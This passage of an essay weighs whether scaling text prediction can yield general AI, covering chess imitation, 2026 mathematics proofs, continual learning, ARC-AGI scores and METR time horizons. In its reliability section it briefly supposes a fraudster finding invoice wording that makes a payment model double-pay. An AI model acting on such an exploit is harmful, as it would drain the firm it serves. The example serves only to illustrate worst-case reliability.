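| Nobody finds the best move | Always wrong | Always wrong |

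Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the moves in online chess games. The training data contained only each game's written moves and result, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at reduced strengths, and a game counted as a loss if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

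Near temperature 0, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player whose games they were trained on. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

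Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because, while a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were less varied, so a vote had less to correct. Voting therefore seems to help least where the writers are already good. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

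### Combining what different people know

A model can outperform the people it imitates in other ways too. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of cooking questions, and a cook does the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test split equally between the two subjects. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the cook wrote 90% of the recipes, a model that matched the text would score 84% on the same test, even at a temperature of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case because the experts write mostly about what they know.

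Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, confirmed this effect in experiments with simulated experts who wrote about a network of fictional facts. They also tested whether a model could answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know who composed a song and another might know where that composer was born. The model had to say where the song's composer was born.

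After training on 80,000 two-step facts of other kinds, a model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, got 20%. The model knew nearly all the separate facts but had difficulty combining them. When it wrote out the intermediate step (the composer's name), it got over 60%.

This is a gain over every expert, though in an artificial setting with a small model. The model reached conclusions that nobody in its training data had reached, but they all followed from facts that somebody had written down. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, which would be needed to find something that doesn't follow from the experts' knowledge. This restriction is less limiting in mathematics than it sounds, because every theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down,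 and the difficulty is in finding a proof.

### Interpolation

In 2022, Elton's *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argued that neural networks would not find such routes, because they work mainly by interpolation. They fill in gaps between their training examples and do badly outside the range of those examples. Suppose you train a network on points from the curve y = x², with x between 0 and 10. It can fit the curve closely in that range without finding the rule. If it continues in a straight line from x = 10, it will predict 300 at x = 20, where the right answer is 400.

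Elton thought that scientific progress depends on theories that extrapolate. Galileo found that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not on the weight attached to it, and that rule applies to pendulums nobody has built. Elton doubted that GPT-N could read about pendulums, come up with such a rule and apply it consistently. At the time, GPT-3 scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing would get 25%.

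The essay allows one exception. Small transformers sometimes learn an arithmetic rule exactly and then get every case right. Elton expected this to be rare, and cited an experiment on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. Researchers built a network that could represent the rules exactly and trained it on more than a million random grids. It could not learn to predict even two steps ahead, though larger networks did better.

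One commenter replied that the interpolation claim is false if taken literally, because no training set has nearly enough examples to cover the possible inputs. If it means that networks interpolate in some abstract space they have learned, the commenter argued, nobody has shown that this limits them much. In the x² example, a language model can also write down "y = x²" and calculate with it, and the formula extrapolates even if the network's own fitted curve doesn't.

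Another commenter quotes a more testable version from Steven Byrnes, who had claimed that models like GPT-N can't get more than a couple of inferential steps away from the concepts that people use often in the training data.

### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics is a good test of both the ceiling and the interpolation claim, because an open problem is one that no writer has solved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On October 6 the company released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that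 the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said would have instantly won a human the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the other papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn.

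Later that month, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Researchers had long accepted it as true, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*. This is particularly clear evidence against the ceiling argument, because a system that only repeated what experts wrote would have kept assuming the hypothesis was true.

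Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards two different ideas that had appeared together in a simplified setting. The proof is based on an argument Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem. That argument relies on a notion of multiplicity that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts,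 and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end of the work.

These results refute the ceiling argument for today's finished systems. Unpublished human work could hardly account for hundreds of results across mathematics, even if it contributed to one of them. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI denies this.

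The interpolation claim is harder to judge. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis lies "between" existing pieces of mathematics, then interpolation is hardly a limit. But the claim could also mean that models recombine existing ideas and never develop new ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's proof of the weaker result used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the ingredients of Alpöge and Claude's proof were completely different. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

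According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that proving the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Byrnes's limit of a couple of steps looks wrong for these systems, because step-by-step reasoning can build a long proof from short steps. The limit may still hold for a model that has to answer at once.

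Elton's pendulum is a different kind of test from proving theorems, because Galileo's rule came from observing the world and proofs don't depend on observation. Success in mathematics is therefore only indirect evidence that a model could find new laws of nature in data.

### How much of the success comes from text prediction

The systems that produced these proofs relied on far more than text prediction. The ceiling argument's premise doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which rewards valid proofs whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to learning by imitation partly because it lacks this kind of feedback.

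According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the developers of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system by reinforcement learning to prove them. When AlphaProof faced a new problem, it generated millions of similar ones and practised on those. A related system, AlphaEvolve, relies on search. A language model writes many candidate solutions as programs, software keeps the best 10%, and the process repeats tens of thousands of times. On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered the best known solutions but improved on some of them.

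In the chess position where 60 players out of 100 fall into the same trap, a vote would always choose the wrong move. A reliable checker would pick out the right move even if only one player in a thousand had found it.

However, search can only choose among the attempts the model makes. If a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. If it writes one once in a trillion attempts, the chance is about one in 200 million. Text prediction makes good attempts likely enough for search to find them, and reinforcement learning then makes them more likely.

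Chess gives a rough idea of how far each method can go. Zhang and colleagues' models imitated players rated 1000 and, through voting, reached about 1500, which is still an amateur rating. AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, without any human games, and beat the strongest program of its day. But chess has simple rules and a clear winner, whereas in mathematics a system that starts with no human knowledge would first have to discover which of the endless possible statements are worth proving.

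OpenAI credits its own results largely to pretraining, because they began after it switched to a base model with a lower loss. But The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company attributed its earlier gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to advances in reinforcement learning and to heavy computation while the model was answering. Nobody has published a test of how many of the 2026 problems a base model could solve, with or without search. The results therefore show that text prediction is a good enough foundation for a model to do better mathematics than the people who wrote its training text, but they leave open whether GPT-N could do so without the additional training and computation.

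They may also depend on mathematics being easy to check. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Feedback on work like that usually has to come from people's ratings. Human ability then limits the model again, though less strictly, because raters can reward only the improvements they recognise. Recognising a better plan is often much easier than making one, so the limit could still be well above what the raters could do themselves.

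## Whether a model can keep learning after training

A trained language model's weights do not change as it is used, whereas a lawyer who joins a firm learns a great deal about its clients in the first year. One objection to GPT-N is that even a perfect copy of what a person could write today would soon fall behind that person, because it would reproduce what human learning had achieved so far but not the process of learning.

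The objection that a model can't keep learning after training doesn't work against a perfect predictor. Given nine years of a student's notebooks, it would have to infer what the student was likely to learn next in order to assign the right probabilities to the tenth year's pages. The dispute is about networks that people can build, which have fixed weights after training and do a limited amount of computation per token.

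### Why copying a learner may not teach learning

Steven Byrnes, who had asked in 2020 whether a transformer could be AGI, argues for the objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion that followed it. He imagines a network that watches another program learn the video game Breakout. The learner starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds of practice. Developers train the watching network to predict the learner's moves, then freeze its weights. Byrnes argues that it could not take over and go on improving as the learner would:

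1. The learner improves by changing its own weights, and each change builds on earlier ones.
2. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token.
3. Each token passes through a limited number of layers, which allows only a few steps that depend on one another.
4. The imitator can therefore copy the play it has seen, but it can't run the process that produced the improvement.

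Byrnes suggests testing a language model by removing all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) from its training text, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail because the concepts build on one another, and it would have to work them all out in a single pass through its layers. Eigenvectors, for example, make sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication. A student would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but sentences that had been gibberish would become familiar as she learned. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

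The obvious reply is that a model can write out its reasoning. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning passes information through a million layers in sequence, which removes the limit in step 3. Each token carries at most about 16 bits, since GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but a page of notes can carry much more. Byrnes answers that the notes only add to the text the model has to read. Its weights haven't changed, so it has to make sense of the books and its own notes from scratch at every token.

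This answer seems too strong, because a good note can explain a new concept in words the model learned in training. But such explanations get longer as concepts build on one another. If each concept in a new field is defined by three others, explaining a concept six levels up takes 729 familiar ones. A student avoids this by learning the intermediate concepts until she can use them without thinking about their definitions. Notes should therefore work well for new ideas with few levels and less well as the levels increase, though nobody knows how many levels are too many.

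One commenter cited experiments in which researchers trained transformers on the learning histories of other programs. The transformers then adapted to new tasks with fixed weights. Byrnes asked whether any of the transformers had found a better strategy than the best one in its training data, as the original program might have done with more practice. The commenter pointed to a graph, then conceded that it didn't show this. Adapting to new tasks is still a kind of learning, but these experiments don't refute Byrnes's central claim.

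### Goals, feedback and the physical world

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to imitation more broadly. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no response is better than another, so the model has no standard for learning from what it does.

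He also argues that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. A learner predicts the result of an action, sees the actual result and adjusts. When asked, a language model may correctly predict what a customer will say next, but if it is wrong, its weights stay the same.

Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives models goals, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he compared to planning, but said that a machine has to learn from experience what consequences actions have in the physical world. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that an intelligent agent's goals needn't be its own, since a servant can be intelligent.

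Sutton's description also fits a model in use better than a model in training. During training, the network predicts each token and adjusts when it is wrong, and some of those tokens record how a customer replied or how an experiment turned out. But this doesn't answer Sutton's big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any training set to cover the particular clients, colleagues and habits a worker will meet, so the worker has to learn them on the job. Patel agreed that human-level intelligence needs the ability to learn on the job, whether or not developers start from a language model.

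Sutton doubts that systems that learn from experience should start from a language model. He accepts that this could work in principle, but says that methods that learn from experience and computation have always outperformed methods built on human knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 are a problem for this view, because developers got them by adding reinforcement learning to models first trained on human text.

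Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are missing several components. He has long argued that a machine needs a model of the physical world, learned largely from sensory data such as video, along with lasting memory and the ability to plan by predicting the results of its actions. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), describes him as thinking that the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. A network trained on video and then frozen might satisfy part of LeCun's demand but none of Byrnes's.

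### Substitutes for changing the weights

Text prediction has already produced one form of learning, called in-context learning. Documents often introduce a term and then use it, so a model predicts them better if it can pick up the term from its first appearance. Brown and colleagues tested this in 2020 by telling GPT-3 that to "farduddle", an invented word, means to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used the word sensibly in a sentence. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning exists but thinks it works only near concepts the model already has. The farduddle example fits his view, since GPT-3 already had the concept of jumping.

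In-context learning lasts only as long as the conversation, so a system needs somewhere else to keep what it learns. AI Engineer (2026) lists two possible places: an external store of notes and the model's weights.

An assistant might have to master a field invented after its training. Suppose the field has one textbook of 150,000 tokens, and the assistant's work adds 50,000 tokens of results and messages each working day. A million-token context window that starts with the textbook in it is full after 17 working days. Six months of work produces about 6 million tokens.

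The assistant could write notes, for example that a client wants measurements in the old units, and read them before each job. Software could also search the full record for relevant passages. Together, these methods would cover much of what Sutton says a worker has to learn, because many of a workplace's peculiarities are facts and preferences that fit in a sentence.

If Byrnes is right, the assistant could repeat the textbook's definitions in the first week but would still be poor in the sixth month at harder problems that require building on them. If his critics are right, it would gradually add better explanations to its notes and solve problems it had failed earlier. The firm could test this by giving the same new problems to two copies of the assistant, one with only the textbook and one with the textbook and six months of notes. If the second copy did much better on problems whose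 answers weren't in the notes, that would show the assistant had learned through its note-taking.

The developer could instead train a new model every six months on everything published in the field. The field's concepts would then be in the weights, where Byrnes thinks understanding has to be. A commenter on his post suggests treating the series of models as the learner, since each one benefits from the failures of the last. But the assistant would be up to six months behind, and it wouldn't learn the firm's private results from public papers.

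Updating the weights for each firm would solve that problem, but Sutton points out that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before. Developers may find faster and safer methods. In February 2026 the AI company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to turn a document almost instantly into a small set of extra weights for a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He also argues that when developers retrain a model on its own experience, the learning comes from the program that gathers the data and runs the training, not from anything the model learned by imitation. That seems right, but it matters more for explaining why the assistant succeeds than for predicting whether it will.

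### Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests come closer than most benchmarks to measuring this kind of learning. François Chollet built them on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. People need about 30 seconds on average. The second version, from March 2025, combines several rules in a puzzle, and people need about 300 seconds.

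*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark's third version, describes a set of small video games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, and extra actions lower it sharply. At launch in March 2026, the four leading models covered in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* all scored below 1%.

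They didn't stay there for long. The table's figures come from the technical report, the organisers' review of that year's results (ARC Prize, 2025), their September post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The systems weren't all tested on the same hidden set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
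|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner, program search | about 20% | – |
| 1 | 2024 | Competition entry, training during the test | 53.5% | – |
| 2 | December 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | about $30 per puzzle |
| 2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | – |
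| 3 | March 2026 | Best leading model | 0.37% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning state kept | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, own notes only | 81.2% | – |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning state kept | 100% | – |

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two people solved each one, so the human baseline is lower than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public. On the 25 games with published results, they completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only 2 of 14 players finished the hardest game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Testing people cost only about $13 per game attempted, plus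 $5 for each one completed.

The most relevant result for the plain GPT-N comes from the first version. According to the technical report, base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, after years of scaling. Progress began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. A base model that fails at puzzles people solve in half a minute is unlikely to master a new field from its textbook, though the puzzles' grid format may be a poor fit for a text model.

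Some of the best competition entries changed their weights during the test. The 2024 entry in the table trained on each puzzle as it arrived. A network called CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters and no earlier training, solved 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles this way. So changing weights can help a system learn a new task quickly, as Byrnes would expect, but other systems later did better without changing theirs.

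Models may also score well on the grid puzzles partly because they saw similar ones in training. Google's Gemini 3 probably did, because it used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the tests. Developers can generate and check millions of these puzzles for training. The third version's games are harder to prepare for this way because their designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games.

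GPT-6 Astra's results on those games are the best evidence that notes can replace some learning in the weights. In the "own notes only" setup, the model chose what to write down and carry forward. It invented a compact notation for each game, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", and relied on it many moves later. This should not have worked if notes were as useless to a frozen network as Byrnes suggests.

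Astra did even better when the software kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed older parts of the conversation. In that setup it scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% with notes alone. So how the system carried information forward mattered more than how long it was set to reason. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone.

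But these games are small. Their designers used only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics, and made each game solvable in about 20 minutes. Astra's notation recorded lengths and positions, concepts it already had. Success at these games shows that a system with fixed weights can learn new rules for familiar kinds of things, but Byrnes's prediction concerns concepts that take a student months to learn. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize hopes to launch the next version of its benchmark in early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

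### A missing ability or a missing component

If Byrnes is right that a frozen transformer can't learn a deep new field, GPT-N might not be generally intelligent, or it might be generally intelligent but need another component before it could do the assistant's job. Chollet's and Sutton's definitions support the first conclusion, Sutton's because he regards a system without goals as merely behaving.

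A commenter on Byrnes's post gives an argument for the second conclusion. If a continually learning machine that everyone agrees is AGI had its weights frozen, then for the next hour it could still do nearly everything it could do before, so it would be strange to say it had instantly lost its general intelligence. Frozen weights therefore don't rule out general intelligence, at least for someone who judges a machine by what it can do now. The argument doesn't show that GPT-N would have general intelligence to begin with, and the frozen machine would still fail at the assistant's job after a few months.

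It also matters how much the added component does. If it is a file of notes, it seems fair to credit the language model with the result. But if it is a new learning algorithm that acquires most of the assistant's knowledge on the job, the language model would be little more than a useful starting point. The assistant's success would then be weak evidence that scaling text prediction had produced AGI. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

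### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far off, even if it needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer. People who think language models lack something essential often infer that it is far off.

Alexander estimates the wait for the next such breakthrough with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough was T years ago, the rule gives a probability of T/(T + t) that the next one is more than t years away. Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so the median wait is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less.

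The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough one chooses. Alexander's timeline includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and if continual learning needs an advance of that size, the median wait is 59 years. He expects progress to be faster than the rule predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. His calculation is a good reason not to be sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it gives little reason to be confident that one is close.

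Alexander also argues that the computing power for a new method already exists. Much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and a company could now test a promising idea at full scale almost immediately. If scaling language models stopped working, companies would try alternatives researchers had already proposed, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. This argument assumes that companies would notice the problem. Models that can't keep learning may still improve from one version to the next at every task that fits in their context window, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Companies might then see scores rise for years and have little reason to look for the missing component.

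## Whether plausible behaviour on average is enough

Even if GPT-N knew everything it needed to know and could keep that knowledge up to date, it might still occasionally make a ruinous mistake. People disagree about whether such mistakes would stop it from being AGI.

A model that makes 1,000 payments a month for a firm and gets 99.9% of them right easily meets an average-case criterion, which requires good behaviour in typical cases but allows failures in rare ones. But if a single wrong payment ruins the month's accounts and errors occur at random, the model's reliability, its chance of completing a whole task without a fatal error, is only 37% for a month's payments. Its worst-case performance is how it behaves on the input it handles worst. A fraudster who found an invoice wording that always triggered a double payment could empty the firm's account, even if the model remained just as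 accurate on honest invoices.

Prediction loss and Legg and Hutter's weighted sum are both averages, so a system can do very well on either and still be unreliable or easy to exploit.

### Decisive tokens

Most of the tokens in a long piece of work matter little, but a few decide whether it succeeds, such as a minus sign in a derivation or the name of the file to delete. Suppose one token in 10,000 is decisive, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.5 where a better model gives it 0.99. The weaker model's loss on that token is higher by ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.68, which raises its average loss over 10,000 tokens by only about 0.00007. OpenAI's base models improved by that much in little more than a day, even at the slow rate of 2022 to early 2026. Yet if each task is 10,000 tokens long, the weaker model fails half its tasks, while the better one fails one in a hundred.

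Reinforcement learning gives the decisive token far more weight. If the score depends on whether the whole task succeeds, raising that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 almost doubles the average score. This is a good reason to expect a reinforcement-trained model to be more reliable than a base model with the same loss. But the score is still an average over the training tasks, so a failure that is very rare in training barely affects it.

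### How language models failed in 2021

In a 2021 draft, nostalgebraist made the best early case against judging models by their average behaviour, arguing that larger models went longer before failing but then fell "just as hard". The draft is now mainly of historical interest.

An average score can hide complete failures. Suppose two models each translate 100 sentences, and a perfect translation scores 1. One model produces 100 slightly clumsy translations worth 0.8 each, and the other produces 80 perfect ones and 20 blank lines. Both average 0.8. janus's experiments on translation from French suggested that GPT-3's published scores were also averages of successes and complete failures.

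Test scores are ambiguous for a similar reason. A student who gets 50% in mathematics has probably learned half the material, or learned all of it and got tired. In nostalgebraist's view, language models mostly lost marks in ways that people seldom do. They failed at random, or because a question said "solve for X" instead of "find X". Sometimes they made a mistake once and then kept repeating it, because the most likely continuation of the text was more work by a student who always makes that mistake.

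janus reported a clear case of sensitivity to wording in a comment on the draft. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, and 50% of the time when it gave ten worked examples. When the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python, the figure was 76%, although that prompt contained no extra information about how to sort.

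These distinctions matter in practice because users can plan around a model's failures only if those failures follow a pattern. A teacher who knows that a student never learned trigonometry, for example, can assign trigonometry problems to someone else.

nostalgebraist summed up the effect of scale by saying that it "converges pointwise but not uniformly", a phrase from mathematics. Improvement is pointwise if, whichever prompt you pick, all sufficiently large models handle it well. It is uniform if some single size is large enough for every prompt at once. A series of models can improve pointwise without improving uniformly, because each one may fix the failures you knew about and still fail badly somewhere else.

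The draft uses a square wave as its comparison, which jumps straight from low to high. You can approximate one by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots near each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. The average error goes to zero while the worst error hardly changes.

Models could improve this way, but the scaling laws don't imply that they do. nostalgebraist's evidence was an impression from reading many samples, all from models that could not revise what they had written. This account also can't be true of a perfect predictor. Nobody would write an encyclopedia article that turns into a film review, so a model that sometimes writes one, as GPT-3 did, has a higher loss than necessary. A perfect predictor would make only the mistakes that people make, at least on prompts that occur in human text.

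### How errors accumulate

Rare failures matter more in long tasks. The table shows the chance of finishing a task if each step has the same independent chance of a fatal error.

| Chance of fatal error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to argue against language models. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens remains acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n. That probability shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and LeCun thought that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

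In 2021 janus had used the same formula to argue for optimism. A model that avoids a fatal error on 90% of tokens almost never completes a 100-token task. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. A modest improvement per token can therefore make a useless system useful quite suddenly. LeCun assumes that the error rate stays fixed as tasks get longer, whereas janus considers what happens when it falls. We can't tell from the formula whether error rates will fall faster than tasks lengthen, but cutting the error rate tenfold does allow tasks about ten times as long.

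The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but one misunderstanding often causes many errors. Suppose a model averages one fatal error per 1,000-step project, but the errors occur in groups of ten. About 90% of projects then contain no fatal errors, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

A more damaging assumption is that a system can't recover from an error. nostalgebraist replied to janus that many poor token choices are merely odd and don't ruin the text. janus had pointed out that mistakes were unusually harmful to GPT-3 because it treated its earlier output as settled unless the prompt gave it a way to revise. Later systems can revise their work. They reason step by step, run their code, and go back when a test fails. A system that makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs 99% of its errors would finish a 1,000-step task 90% of the time. Without repairs, it would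 finish about once in 23,000 attempts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. If each of its 17 million lines had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, only about one attempt in 24 million would have been correct. Lean prevented errors from accumulating by rejecting faulty steps. LeCun's argument therefore fails as a general argument against systems built on language models. It still has some force where nothing checks the work, as with the plain GPT-N, which can rely only on its own continuation.

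### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's estimates of the length of task that a model can complete are the most widely cited measurements of success on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's researchers measure a task's length by timing skilled people on it, and they normally run each AI agent on the task six times. They then fit a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find where it crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone.

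In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the original results, METR wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one step. We would expect this if errors accumulate from step to step.

Time horizons have grown much longer since August 2025, when GPT-5's was two or three hours. Lee notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements beyond that length were unreliable because the tasks were too few or too easy.

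Gary Marcus objected that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliability. He pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that models that seemed to have outgrown METR's tasks would still have plenty of room to improve if the standard were 80% or 95%. The published 80% figures support him. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

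METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple model that fills in the missing figures. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive element:

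P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on one-hour tasks will succeed 49% of the time on two-hour tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model gives these results:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
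| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon of 4 hours is close to the predicted 5.2, given the noise in the measurements. If the rest of the table is roughly right, an agent that can often do two days' work can be trusted with only about 15 minutes of work when failure would have serious consequences. Under the model, horizons at every success rate grow in proportion, so the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours after about six more doublings of the 50% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

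Extrapolating this way is risky because a doubling may be harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

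### Lapses and missing abilities

Ord's model fits average success rates better than it fits results on individual tasks. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, it would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% average therefore came from differences between tasks, and GPT-5 seems to have lacked something required by the tasks it always failed.

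OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' use of agents suggest that the kind of work affects success far more than its length does. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the agents' success rate as 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about 21%. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at writing code to run and serve models only 25%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so comparisons over time are less reliable than comparisons between kinds of work.

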